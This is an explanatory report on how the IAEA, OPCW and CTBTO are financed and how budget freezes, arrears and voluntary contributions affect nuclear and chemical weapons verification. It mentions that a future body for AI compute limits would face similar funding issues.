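# How international verification bodies are paid for, and what verifying limits on AI compute would cost

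## How a verification body gets and spends its money

An international verification body is an organisation that checks whether states are keeping a treaty they have joined. Three standing bodies cover nuclear and chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, carries out safeguards, which are inspections and other checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants and the destruction of chemical weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Its treaty is not yet in force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The CTBTO is therefore formally still a preparatory commission, but its 187 member states owe dues.

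International verification bodies get almost all their money from governments, including those whose sites they inspect. These governments also vote on the size of the budget, and how they pay largely determines how many inspections a body can carry out. Proposals for international limits on AI compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run large AI models) would call for a similar body, which would also depend on money from the states it inspects.

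### What the money buys

The IAEA's operational budget goes mostly to staff. This budget is €436.1 million for 2026 and is part of the agency's regular budget, which members approve and fund through compulsory dues. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts €324.1 million of it, or 74 percent, under salaries and benefits. Shared services at the Vienna headquarters complex take 8 percent, outside contractors 6 percent, equipment and software 4 percent, and travel 4 percent. These shares cover the whole agency, which also works on reactor safety, cancer care and farming, so they are only a rough guide to what inspecting costs.

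A payroll of that size is hard to cut quickly, so if dues don't arrive in the middle of a year, the agency has to cut first from the remaining quarter of its budget, which includes travel and equipment. The agency must also pay for retired officials' health insurance, a future bill that stood at €409 million at the end of 2023, with no reserve set aside to meet it.

A sensor network has different costs. The test-ban treaty calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and 293 of the stations had been certified by the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive particles and gases, and the laboratories analyse radioactive samples. Of the organisation's 325 staff, 103 work in the division that processes the data, 78 in the one that looks after the stations,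 and only 33 on preparing for on-site inspections. In 2025 the secretariat did maintenance or support work at more than 130 stations and committed $96.0 million to purchases, including the repair of an undersea listening station. The organisation spent $158.0 million in total, against a budget of $139.3 million. Multi-year special funds, chiefly one for capital investment, covered much of the difference.

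Verification bodies spend only part of their budgets on verification. At the IAEA, nuclear verification takes 39 percent of the operational regular budget. In its 2026–2027 budget decision, the OPCW (2025) assigns €33.2 million of €82.9 million, or 40 percent, to its verification chapter. The rest goes mainly to administration and to help for member states, although some of the administration also supports the inspectors.

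### Four sources of money

A treaty can draw on four kinds of funding, and most bodies mix them.

- Assessed contributions are the compulsory yearly payments that members owe under a treaty or statute. For 2026 the IAEA's members owe €439.0 million between them.
- Extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary money or help from outside the regular budget, often tied to a named purpose. The European Union has given more than €36 million since 2006 towards test-ban verification and training, by the EU's own count.
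- Reimbursement means that the inspected state (the one on whose territory the inspection takes place) pays the body back. A country with chemical weapons to destroy refunds the OPCW for the inspectors who monitor the work.
- Each side can also pay for itself, with no common budget at all. When the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missile sites under the INF treaty of 1987, each government paid its own inspectors.

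The standing bodies rely mainly on the first two. The IAEA's 2024 financial statements show total revenue of €724.1 million, of which €423.3 million came from assessed contributions. Reimbursement provides roughly a third of one percent of the budget at both the OPCW, which expects about €248,000 from it in 2026, and the IAEA, which expects about €1.5 million under safeguards agreements.

Voluntary money has drawbacks because donors can earmark it, requiring the body to spend it only on a stated activity, or stop giving. In 2024 the IAEA's voluntary cash income fell by 11.4 percent while its assessed income rose by 2 percent. An inspectorate that relied on donations might also seem to work for its donors. According to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, the IAEA's regular budget must pay for safeguards inspections, and donors may support only activities such as research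 and training.

### Who owes how much

These bodies divide the compulsory part using the United Nations scale of assessment, which sets the percentage of the UN's own budget that each member state pays. The General Assembly fixes the scale for three years at a time, currently 2025 to 2027, and it is meant to reflect each state's capacity to pay.

Other bodies cannot copy the table as it stands, because their membership differs from the UN's and the percentages no longer add up to 100. The correction is simple arithmetic, and the IAEA, in *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), sets it out. The UN percentages of its 180 members add up to 99.965. The agency takes out the largest payer, whose share it fixes at 25 percent instead of the UN's 22, and the 21 smallest, who stay at 0.001 percent each. The states in between hold 77.944 points on the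 UN scale and have to cover the 74.979 points that remain. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

74.979 / 77.944 = 0.962

and the agency multiplies each of those states' UN percentages by this coefficient. A country that pays 5 percent of the UN budget has a base rate of about 4.8 percent at the IAEA.

When the nuclear non-proliferation treaty brought many developing countries under inspection, members agreed in 1971 to relieve them of part of the cost of safeguards, which the agency calls shielding. The agency has been withdrawing that relief in stages since 2006. Only the least developed countries still receive any, and they now pay 88 percent of their base rate towards safeguards. To cover the shortfall, 32 other members pay more than their base rates.

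Members of the OPCW pay according to the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership. A yearly conference of all the treaty's parties decides each member's share (OPCW, 2025).

The United States is the largest payer. Its 25 percent share of the IAEA's assessed budget comes to about €110 million, or three months of the agency's work. Its share at the OPCW is 22 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021). The effects of hundreds of small payment decisions average out over a year, but nothing offsets the decision of a member that owes a quarter of the budget. If that member left and the budget stayed the same, every other member's bill would rise by a third. Late payment can also leave an agency short of money. In June 2026 the IAEA's head told its board that the agency could cover its operations only until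 mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* statement (2026).

### Who proposes and who approves

The staff propose a budget and the member states decide on it, usually in two or three rounds. At the IAEA, the Director General submits a draft two-year budget in the first quarter of the year before the budget period starts. Member states then bargain over it in a working group and in a budget committee, which meets in May. The Board of Governors, a smaller group of states, recommends a text in June, and the General Conference of all members adopts it. Mayhew and Kirsten say the usual sticking point is the balance between the agency's promotional work, such as technical help to developing countries, and its policing.

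The OPCW follows the same pattern. According to the Congressional Research Service, its Director-General drafts the budget, a 41-member Executive Council reviews it and the conference of all parties approves it, with a two-thirds majority needed for both review and approval. At the test-ban body, a working group on finance examines the secretariat's proposal before the full commission decides. The commission's members look for consensus, which can take time. In June 2026 they had still not agreed on a budget for 2027.

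A state that pays 0.001 percent of the budget has one vote in the full conference, the same as a state that pays 25 percent. Small payers have less power over the budget than this suggests. A majority could in principle outvote the largest payer and adopt a bigger budget, but it would still have to collect that payer's share.

### Late payment, arrears and the cash reserve

An approved budget allows a verification body to spend money, but the cash arrives only when members pay. Two kinds of delay are easy to confuse.

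A state is late in paying its IAEA dues if it has not paid by 1 January or thirty days after the Director General requests payment by letter, whichever is later. If it still owes the money on 1 January of the following year, the debt becomes arrears. The distinction matters because late payments and arrears often have different causes. The Congressional Research Service explains that the United States has at times been behind at the OPCW because its financial year begins in October and the organisation's begins in January. In such cases the money eventually arrives. Arrears more often mean that a government cannot pay or does not want to.

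The number of late payers that fall into arrears varies from year to year. By 31 December 2024, the test-ban body had collected 95.4 percent of the dollar part of that year's dues. A year later, the figure was 84.3 percent, and only 104 states had paid in full. The OPCW counted 32 states in arrears in November 2025.

Payments can arrive too late to be useful. A body cannot hire inspectors or book laboratories in March with money that comes in December, so part of the programme goes undone and the accounts record the late money as a "cash surplus". The OPCW now avoids that phrase in its budget decisions because it suggests that the organisation had money to spare. It says that most such balances come from dues received too late to spend that year.

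Verification bodies keep a working capital fund, a small reserve that covers spending until members pay. At the IAEA, members advance the money for this fund in proportion to their base rates. The OPCW aims to hold €8 million to €9 million, enough for five or six weeks of its budget. A member with a 22 percent share owes the OPCW about €17.6 million a year, so if that member didn't pay, the shortfall would be about twice the fund. Because the body has to refill the fund from dues when they arrive, the fund can cover late payments but does little to replace payments that never come.

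The usual sanction for not paying is loss of the vote, a rule the UN Charter also contains. At the IAEA, it applies once a state's arrears equal or exceed its dues for the preceding two years. Under the IAEA's guidelines on contributions, the state can regain its vote by paying only what it owes from before those two years, plus one euro, and any advance it owes to the working capital fund. It can also ask for a payment plan of up to ten years or plead extraordinary circumstances before the General Conference.

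Losing the vote is a fairly weak threat against a big contributor. A state can stay just under two years behind on its dues indefinitely and keep voting. For a state that pays 25 percent of the budget, two years of dues equal half of the body's annual budget.

### Zero real growth and zero nominal growth

Member states have long tried to hold these budgets down, and they have two rules for doing it. Under zero real growth the budget rises only with prices, so that it buys the same amount every year. Under zero nominal growth the cash total does not rise at all, and inflation eats into it. The names sound alike, but the effects drift apart quickly. Take a budget of 100, held flat for five years while prices rise 3 percent a year:

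100 / 1.03⁵ = 86.3

The body still receives 100 at the end, but it buys only what about 86 bought at the start. Under zero real growth, it would receive 116 by then.

The IAEA moved from the first rule to the second for 2026. Its secretariat had proposed an increase of 3.8 percent in each of 2026 and 2027 to keep up with prices, but the members removed it. The agency puts the loss at €51.0 million over the two years. That is about €17 million in 2026 and €34 million in 2027, because the second year's budget lacks both increases. In May 2026 the G-77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, noted that the draft budget update for 2027 again left out the increase.

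The 3.8 percent is open to dispute because only about 2 points of it are forecast inflation in the euro area. The other 1.8 are a correction factor in the agency's formula. On the forecast alone, the real cut would be roughly half as deep. Governments that favour a freeze also tend to argue that it forces an organisation to find savings. The IAEA did identify €4.4 million of efficiencies for the two years, but that was less than a tenth of what it gave up.

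A freeze can also push work out of the common budget. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* describes governments that insisted on tight budgets and then made voluntary payments for the programmes they considered vital. Total funding may not fall as a result, but donors choose what their voluntary payments are spent on.

A body with a frozen budget may also do less. The OPCW's budget for 2026 provides for 210 inspections of the chemical industry, compared with 241 for 2027. In its *Agenda 10(e)* statement, India welcomed the zero-nominal-growth budget but objected to the lower number, saying that 241 inspections would have fitted within the same limit. Managers and member states therefore still choose which activities to protect, and the freeze alone does not determine the number of inspections.

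### The budgets side by side

The total for the test-ban body (CTBTO) is also frozen for 2026, so that year is convenient for comparison. The 2027 figures were still provisional or under negotiation in mid-2026. The IAEA and the CTBTO both collect dues partly in euros and partly in dollars, and add them together as if one euro equalled one dollar, so their totals don't reflect market exchange rates. The IAEA's figure excludes voluntary contributions.

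| Body | Budget for 2026 | Part for verification |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA (regular budget) | €442.1 million | €172.4 million for safeguards |
| OPCW | €82.9 million | €33.2 million |
| CTBTO | $139.3 million ($80.6 million plus €58.7 million) | Two-thirds of staff work on verification |

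## The IAEA's regular budget and the strain on nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. Member states have held the budget down for about forty years, but for most of that time they let it rise with prices. Meanwhile, inspectors have had more countries, sites and nuclear material to check.

### From growth to a freeze

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty took effect in 1970 and obliged every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The IAEA then had to inspect many more countries, and Mayhew and Kirsten say its budget rose fairly regularly in real terms to pay for this. Safeguards became the agency's largest programme in the late 1970s. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, estimates that they took up almost half of the budget in the early 1980s.

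Western governments then tried to stop budgets from rising across the UN system, and from 1985 they held the IAEA to zero real growth in most years. The firmest supporters of the limit belong to the Geneva Group, founded in 1964, whose members each pay more than 1 percent of the budgets of UN organisations. In 2016 the group had 17 members, including Japan, Germany, France and Russia, with the United States and the United Kingdom as permanent chairs. The members don't speak as a bloc at IAEA meetings, but they coordinate their statements and sometimes lobby the staff together.

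The group's members have disagreed about what the limit should cover. The United States has often argued that it should apply only to spending beyond the agency's statutory duties, which would let the safeguards budget grow faster than inflation. Canada, with Japan's support, wanted increases only for inflation. In 2003, with the Bush administration's backing, members agreed to a one-off increase of 10 percent, spread over 2004 to 2007.

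Later requests were much less successful, as Findlay's figures show.

| Budget year | Increase the Director General requested | Increase members approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 percent over 2008 and 2009 | 2.8 percent, for prices only |
| 2010 | 11 percent | 5.4 percent, half of it for prices |
| 2011 | 11 percent | 3 percent, a third of it for prices |
| 2012 | Just over 5 percent | 2.1 percent, about half of it for prices |
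| 2016 | 1.7 percent | 1.5 percent |

Findlay blames both sides for these disputes. The board negotiated inefficiently, and the staff gave little evidence for the increases they wanted and repeated the request for 11 percent during a financial crisis. In 2008 a commission of eminent persons called for the budget to grow by about €50 million a year in real terms for several years. The commission relied on the agency's own estimate of its needs, so the recommendation adds little independent evidence.

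The 2026 budget freeze removed even the usual adjustment for prices, and the draft budget for 2027 continues the freeze. The Group of 77 (2026) stated for the record that the freeze sets no precedent.

### The budget since 2014

The figures below are for the operational regular budget, which excludes a small capital budget (€6.0 million in 2026). Figures up to 2023 come from Mayhew and Kirsten, and later ones come from the IAEA's *The Agency’s Budget Update for 2025* (2024) and its budget for 2026–2027. The 2024 safeguards figure is an estimate based on the 2025 figure with that year's 2.2 percent price adjustment removed.

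| Year | Operational regular budget (€ million) | Safeguards (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 341.7 | 131.0 |
| 2015 | 345.3 | 132.5 |
| 2016 | 351.3 | 135.0 |
| 2017 | 358.2 | 139.3 |
| 2018 | 362.5 | 142.0 |
| 2019 | 369.0 | 145.3 |
| 2020 | 377.4 | 148.7 |
| 2021 | 383.5 | 151.1 |
| 2022 | 390.2 | 153.7 |
| 2023 | 415.9 | 163.8 |
| 2024 | 426.4 | about 168 |
| 2025 | 435.8 | 171.4 |
| 2026 | 436.1 | 171.4 |
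| 2027 (planned) | 436.1 | 171.4 |

The agency's plans for 2026 come to a much larger sum, €759 million. This includes technical aid and €187.6 million of work outside the regular budget, for which the agency has to find donors.

Between 2014 and 2022 the IAEA's regular budget grew by 14 percent, or 1.7 percent a year, and the safeguards portion grew by 17 percent. Euro-area inflation was below 1.7 percent in most of those years and rose sharply only from 2021, so the agency's purchasing power probably held steady or grew slightly until then. The squeeze shown in these figures began with the 2023 budget.

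Members had at first approved an increase of 1.7 percent for that year. Prices then rose much faster than expected, and the Director General came back with a revised budget. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, the agency needed an increase of 11.6 percent over 2022 to keep its purchasing power. A special session of the General Conference approved 6.6 percent. In millions of euros, the two increases work out as follows:

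needed: 390.2 × 1.116 = 435.5

approved: 390.2 × 1.066 = 416.0

The agency was therefore about €19.5 million short, and its budget bought 4.5 percent less than the year before (1.066 / 1.116 = 0.955). The safeguards programme needed €171.5 million and received €163.8 million. Neither budget reached the level required for 2023 until 2025, when prices had risen again. Members compensated the agency for new inflation in 2024 and 2025 but never made up the 2023 loss.

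The agency's own price adjustments can serve as a rough price index for the years since 2022. After the 11.6 percent for 2023, it asked for €427.7 million for 2024, which Mayhew and Kirsten describe as zero real growth and which implies a price rise of 2.8 percent. The adjustment for 2025 was 2.2 percent. For 2026 and 2027 the index uses the 3.8 percent a year that members refused. Multiplied together, these give the rise in its prices from 2022 to 2027:

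1.116 × 1.028 × 1.022 × 1.038 × 1.038 = 1.263

Dividing each year's budget by the index for that year gives its value in 2022 prices.

| Year | Operational regular budget at 2022 prices (€ million) | Safeguards at 2022 prices (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 390 | 154 |
| 2023 | 373 | 147 |
| 2024 | 372 | about 146 |
| 2025 | 372 | 146 |
| 2026 | 358 | 141 |
| 2027 (planned) | 345 | 136 |

On this measure, the agency will be able to buy about 12 percent less in 2027 than in 2022, and the loss is about the same for safeguards. This estimate is probably high because the 3.8 percent includes a correction factor. If prices rise by only 2 percent in each of 2026 and 2027, the 2027 budget is worth €357 million at 2022 prices, a loss of about 8 percent.

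### Who pays to inspect whom

Under the standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published in 1972, the state and the agency each pay their own costs. The state pays for its own records of nuclear material and for the officials who receive the inspectors. The agency pays for the inspectors and for any extra samples or measurements they request. The agency also reimburses the state for other unusual expenses that the agency's requests cause, if it agreed to do so beforehand.

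The agency pays its share of the cost from the common budget, so a country with a large nuclear industry does not pay higher dues for the extra inspections it needs. Findlay compares what members contribute to safeguards with what their inspections cost. In 2013 the United States contributed €57.9 million (€22.2 million of it voluntary), about a third of all safeguards funding. The agency spent almost nothing on inspections there, because safeguards in states with nuclear weapons cover only a few selected sites. Italy, which has no nuclear power stations, also contributed far more than its inspections cost. Iran's inspections cost about €12.1 million more than Iran contributed.

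Findlay argues for sharing the cost, even though these gaps can look unfair, because every state benefits from knowing that its neighbours are not building nuclear weapons. Charging inspected states would also give them a financial reason to resist extra visits.

The common budget also has to cover sudden increases in the cost of inspecting one country. Inspections in Iran cost €3.1 million in 2009 and €12.47 million in 2014, almost a tenth of that year's safeguards budget. The 2015 nuclear deal added work that the agency priced at €9.2 million a year. Members covered such costs with voluntary contributions at first, but Findlay worried that once Iran was out of the news, they would expect the agency to pay for the work from a budget that wasn't growing.

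Shielding, which reduces poorer members' safeguards dues, once covered most members. A state qualified if its income per head was less than a third of the average for the ten richest members. Shielding is now being phased out, with states given between seven and 25 years to reach their full rate, depending on their income. The deadlines for the first three groups fell in 2012, 2017 and 2022, and the least developed countries have until 2030.

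Fairness was the main argument for ending shielding. In 2015 China saved nearly €1.8 million through shielding, more than any other state, while the United States paid about €2 million extra. Greece had lost its shielding in 2012 and could not get it back when its economy collapsed, although Saudi Arabia, which was richer, was still shielded in 2015. Shielded states saved €6.1 million in total that year, less than 5 percent of the safeguards budget. Other members made up the difference, so ending shielding changes who pays for inspections but brings the agency no extra money.

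China has since become one of the two largest payers. China and the United States together pay 45 percent of the budget, according to APLN. China was not in the Geneva Group in 2016, so the large payers that want to limit the budget no longer all belong to that group.

### The bargain over technical aid

Developing countries have another reason to be wary of larger safeguards budgets. Many joined the IAEA for help with nuclear medicine, farming or power, and they saw inspections take a growing share of the money in the 1970s. The agency's statute requires the regular budget to pay for administration and safeguards, but not for technical aid projects, which depend on a separate voluntary fund.

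In 1981 the General Conference, where developing countries have a majority, called for technical aid to move into the regular budget or to get equally predictable funding. The main donors refused to put it in the regular budget because they feared that developing countries would then block increases for safeguards until aid got as much or more. Under the board's compromise, members agree on a target for the aid fund, and each has a suggested share based on the scale of assessment. In the decade before Findlay's study, aid spending ranged from 50 to about 70 percent of the regular safeguards budget.

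According to leaked American cables that Findlay cites, a French diplomat at a lunch in Vienna in 2010 called technical aid "the price we pay" for developing countries' acceptance of safeguards. Developing countries see aid as one of the agency's main purposes. In May 2026 the Group of 77 again asked for a budget that gives peaceful uses, safety and safeguards equal importance. It also wants the aid target to change in line with the regular budget.

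As a result, each programme's share of the budget hardly changes. Safeguards took 38 percent of the operational budget in 2014 and take 39 percent in 2026. Managing technical aid took 7 percent in both years. If every programme has to keep its share, an extra €10 million for inspections requires a budget increase of about €25 million, not counting any increase in the aid fund. This makes the regular budget an expensive way for a large payer to get more inspections.

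Members can also pass over safeguards when they choose their priorities. The priorities in the 2016–2017 budget were technical aid, safety, security, laboratory renovation and nuclear energy. Safeguards was the only major programme missing from the list, even though the budget's introduction described a growing need for verification.

### More work, and the cost of an inspection

Safeguards work has grown for decades. Findlay cites a US government estimate that the number of facilities under safeguards more than tripled over 25 years, while the amount of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the materials most useful for weapons, grew sixfold. By the time he wrote, 127 countries also had in force an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

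Nearly every country already has a safeguards agreement, so the number with one has almost stopped growing. Agreements were in force in 190 countries in 2024 and, according to the IAEA, in 191 by June 2025. New work now comes mainly from nuclear plants and the material they use. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes Massimo Aparo, the head of the agency's safeguards department, as saying that the amounts of material and facilities continue to increase. As they do, even a budget that keeps up with inflation pays for less checking per site each year.

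In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA. That is a little over two a year per site, though some sites get far more visits than others. Dividing the safeguards budget for that year by the number of activities gives a rough average cost:

€168 million / 3,000 = €56,000

The money also pays for laboratories, cameras, satellite images and the analysts who assess each country as a whole, so the visit itself costs much less than this figure. But the figure leaves out voluntary contributions and the agency's central administration, and including a proportional share of administration would raise it to about €72,000. The safeguards budget comes to about €129,000 per site each year.

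Estimates of the number of inspectors differ widely. APLN gave a figure of about 800 in September 2026, whereas Findlay put it at around 250 and said it had been steady for several years. The agency rarely publishes a figure and prefers to count days of inspection, but its accounts allow a rough check. Dividing its planned 2026 payroll of €324.1 million by its 2014 staff of about 2,560 gives roughly €127,000 a person. If the safeguards programme spends the same share of its budget on staff as the whole agency does, 74 percent, it can pay for about 1,000 people.

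If the department had 800 inspectors, only about 200 people would be left to run the laboratories, maintain the equipment, study satellite images and manage the department. The figure of 800 therefore seems to count most of the department's staff, not just its inspectors. Findlay's figure is ten years old and may now be too low, but it is more plausible.

### What the squeeze changed

The agency has about as many inspectors as before but more sites to visit, so it has to spend fewer inspector-days on each site or find other ways to check it. It has adapted partly by planning inspections for each country as a whole. Under the older approach, how often inspectors visited a facility depended largely on its type and the material in it. State-level planning uses everything the agency knows about a country, including its nuclear sites and research, to send inspectors where signs of a secret weapons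 effort would most likely appear.

In countries with an additional protocol, the agency can inspect declared sites less often once it has concluded that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The staff expected this to save a lot of money, but the agency's external auditor reported in 2012 that the staff had not been able to show the savings in figures. A 2010 study for the US Department of Energy had predicted that the change would cost more than it saved because the agency would need more training and more analysts, and the number of analysts did rise.

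This change had other causes besides the budget. The agency began strengthening safeguards in 1991 so that it could detect secret nuclear activities as well as check declared ones, and it would have needed more analysts in any case. Findlay likewise attributes the move to remote monitoring to both better technology and tight budgets.

Remote cameras save inspectors' time and are meant to make up for a shortage of inspectors, but the IAEA has to pay for them in advance and may not have the money. In 2016–2017 it needed to replace 200 to 250 old cameras at a cost of about €7 million, roughly €30,000 each, and its regular budget included no money for this. That budget listed €13.5 million of unfunded safeguards work, equal to a tenth of the safeguards programme.

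The agency has put off larger investments for longer. Its laboratories near Vienna deteriorated so much that they didn't meet its own safety and security recommendations until a special fund and outside donations paid for their renewal. It also delayed improvements to its computer systems. When Findlay wrote, the agency still could not come close to affording environmental sampling over wide areas, which could reveal undeclared nuclear plants. According to the IAEA, its capital budget for 2026 is €6.0 million, and another €28.2 million of capital projects have no regular funding.

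### Has the limit forced useful savings?

The payers have a good case for the limit in its first decades. In 2012 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN organisations are run, found that zero real growth had pushed the IAEA to look for savings and keep reforming. The agency improved its planning and accounting and cut back on travel and consultants. Under one scheme, each department had to cut its own budget by 5 percent and then compete for the money this freed up. Members could also point to good reviews, such as the perfect score for value for money that the US budget office gave the agency in 2006.

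The same UN inspectors also said the limit had to some extent kept the agency from investing in buildings and technology. They said the agency spent only 0.6 percent of its budget on training, compared with about 1 percent at many other UN bodies. Findlay concludes that the limit probably made the agency leaner, but that the harm from underinvestment took years to become visible. A government looking at one budget at a time would easily have missed it.

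The agency has found smaller savings in each recent budget: €10.7 million a year for 2022–2023, €6.8 million for 2024–2025 and €4.4 million for 2026–2027. It abolished 29.6 full-time posts in the first of these periods and a net 17.8 in the second, mostly by automating office work. The easier savings seem to be running out, though three budgets are not much evidence.

The savings identified since the 2022 budget add up to €11.2 million, about a quarter to a third of the purchasing power the budget will have lost by 2027. At 2022 prices, the budget will be worth about €45 million less in 2027 than in 2022, or about €33 million less on the lower estimate of inflation. Some of the savings were also needed for other expenses, such as the €4.8 million in higher energy costs that the agency had to absorb in 2025. Greater efficiency therefore can't make up for most of the loss, and the agency has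 to do less, put off spending or find other money.

It is harder to show that inspections have already suffered. The agency still carried out more than 3,000 field activities in 2024, after the real-terms cut of 2023, although that count doesn't measure how thorough they were. Safeguards agreements are legally binding, so managers have good reason to protect inspections and cut elsewhere first. The agency also stated in its 2026–2027 budget that the quality of its work will not suffer, which weakens its case for more money because members who want to keep the freeze can cite that statement.

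The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) is firmer than the agency's budget document, calling the consecutive freezes "real cuts" and warning that they will eventually affect the agency's programmes. The EU also expects safeguards to need more money, because the agency must meet its legal obligations and inspect a growing amount of material. Even so, the EU was prepared to support the frozen draft budget for 2027 for the sake of consensus.

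## Voluntary money and national support programmes at the IAEA

The IAEA tries to fill part of the gap left by its frozen regular budget with extrabudgetary (voluntary) contributions. In its 2026 budget, it plans safeguards work worth €223.7 million and has to find donors for €51.3 million of it, or 23 percent. Most donors are governments, and the agency does not normally use their contributions for inspections.

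### What gifts may pay for

The General Conference authorised the Board of Governors to accept voluntary contributions in one of its first resolutions. The regular budget is supposed to pay for inspections, including inspectors' travel, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. Inspections depend increasingly on donors for tools and skills, such as equipment, software, better measurement techniques and training.

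The agency also has a policy against paying inspectors' salaries from gifts, according to WTTL, a trade newsletter that summarised a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. The regular budget therefore limits the number of inspectors. The rule makes political sense because a government will probably accept an inspector paid by all members more readily than one paid by a rival.

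For 2026, the regular budget also provides €25.0 million for safeguards instruments, €18.2 million for computer systems and €12.6 million for laboratory analysis, and donors add to these amounts. An inspector whose salary comes from dues may therefore use a camera that a donor bought. The rule keeps donors from paying for the visit, but the result can still depend on what they gave.

Gifts to the IAEA can be cash or help in kind, such as equipment or staff. Donors usually earmark cash for particular activities, and Mayhew and Kirsten say donors often choose these activities from the agency's published needs. A single gift can also serve several purposes. Belgium's gift of €1.7 million for one year covers non-proliferation, medicine, agriculture, gender and security, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Belgium supports civilian nuclear development through the International Atomic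 Energy Agency (IAEA)*.

### How a support programme works

Much of the help for safeguards comes through Member State Support Programmes, which give the agency research, equipment, training or experts. The first began in 1977, and there were 23 in 2023. There are now 24, according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. The European Commission runs one, and countries including the United States, Russia, China, Argentina and South Africa run the other 23. Any member of the agency may start a programme, but only about one in eight has done so.

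The agency begins by working out what it needs. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes how all the divisions of the safeguards department, from working staff to directors, suggest or review capabilities that the department lacks. Section heads and directors then rank the suggestions by five criteria:

- how much the capability would help to detect violations
- how much time or money it would save
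- whether its benefits would justify the cost
- how serious the problem is that it would solve
- how soon the department needs it

Senior managers review the ranking, and the department publishes only the items it expects to need outside help with. The 2026 list marks 17 of them as top priorities. They include finding the age of uranium and plutonium in environmental samples, inspecting floating reactors and tracking casks of nuclear material in transit without an inspector present. Each entry describes the result the agency wants, and laboratories can propose their own ways to achieve it.

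A second document, which the agency updates every two years, sets out plans for development and testing to meet these needs. The 2022–2023 edition, the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, ran to 212 pages and reported progress on the previous plans. Governments use the document to choose tasks to support. A small team at the agency reviews new tasks and arranges yearly meetings to review the national programmes, according to the IAEA's job advertisement *Team Leader (SG-Support Programmes)(P4)* (2026).

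The government can then send money, carry out research in its own laboratories, donate equipment or open a nuclear site for training. It can also send a "cost-free expert", a specialist whose government pays for them to work at the agency. Junior professional officers work under a similar arrangement but are early in their careers.

One recent project under these programmes produced a floating robot that checks used fuel rods in storage pools, and it has passed its first field test. The programmes also support a lot of routine work. They help provide more than 90 training courses a year for inspectors and other safeguards staff, and help maintain 16 specialised software applications. Laboratories in the agency's network have analysed more than 1,000 samples with their support.

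Governments that run support programmes benefit because their specialists gain experience inside the agency and work directly with its technical staff. The agency also advertises that a support programme requires no annual commitment. This makes it easier for a government to join, but the agency needs training and software maintenance every year.

### How much donors give

Voluntary spending on safeguards was €29.8 million in 2016, 10.9 percent more than in 2015, according to agency figures that Ilgar reported for the news agency Trend. The regular safeguards budget for 2016, after adjustment, was €133.1 million. The voluntary share of the total was therefore

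29.8 / (133.1 + 29.8) = 18 percent

The 2026 and 2027 amounts in the table below are what the agency hopes to raise, so they can't be compared directly with its spending in 2015 and 2016.

| Year | Voluntary money for safeguards (€ million) | Share of all safeguards money |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (spent) | about 26.9 | about 17 percent |
| 2016 (spent) | 29.8 | 18 percent |
| 2026 (sought) | 51.3 | 23 percent |
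| 2027 (sought) | 41.7 | 19 percent |

If donors gave only as much in 2026 as the agency spent in 2016, €21.5 million of the planned work would be unfunded. Most of the money sought for 2026 is for ordinary safeguards operations (€33.5 million) and capital projects (€11.1 million). The agency also relies on donors for most of a smaller budget line, "other verification activities", which needs €5.0 million in donations and €3.2 million from the regular budget.

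The United States has been by far the largest donor. Findlay put its voluntary contribution to safeguards in 2013 at €22.2 million, equal to about four-fifths of all voluntary safeguards spending two years later. The Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021) puts US voluntary contributions to the whole agency at $94.8 million a year for 2017 to 2020, almost as much as the country's compulsory dues. Most of that money went to technical aid, so the total is a poor measure of support for inspections. China has also become a significant donor, according to APLN.

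### Who paid to verify the Iran deal

In the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA had to check those limits, and it already relied on donors for similar work. When Iran and the other governments extended an earlier, temporary deal in 2014, the agency estimated that the extra monitoring would cost about €5.5 million. It needed €4.6 million from voluntary contributions, according to International Business Times.

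World Nuclear News' *Amano seeks extra funding to manage Iran agreement* breaks down the €9.2 million a year that Director General Yukiya Amano requested for the 2015 deal. About €3 million was for Iran's additional protocol. The other €6.2 million, which included the cost of inspectors, was for checking the commitments in the deal itself. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Amano did not propose changing the 2016 regular budget. The extra money therefore had to come from outside that budget until the end of 2016.

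*Vigorous Verification in Iran* (Hibbs, 2016) reports that donors covered the full amount for 2016. Voluntary money therefore paid for inspectors in Iran that year, although the agency's policy normally rules this out. Under the plan for later years, which followed the policy again, the regular budget would pay €5.2 million a year from 2017 for the additional protocol and the inspectors, and donors would pay the remaining €4 million for measures that only the deal required.

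Hibbs gives two reasons for the change. The agency did not want its work in Iran to depend on the wishes of individual donors, and many members, perhaps most, were unwilling to contribute. Diplomats widely assumed that the United States would pay if nobody else did.

Later figures come from the Director General's reports to the board, namely IAEA (2023), IAEA (2024) and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

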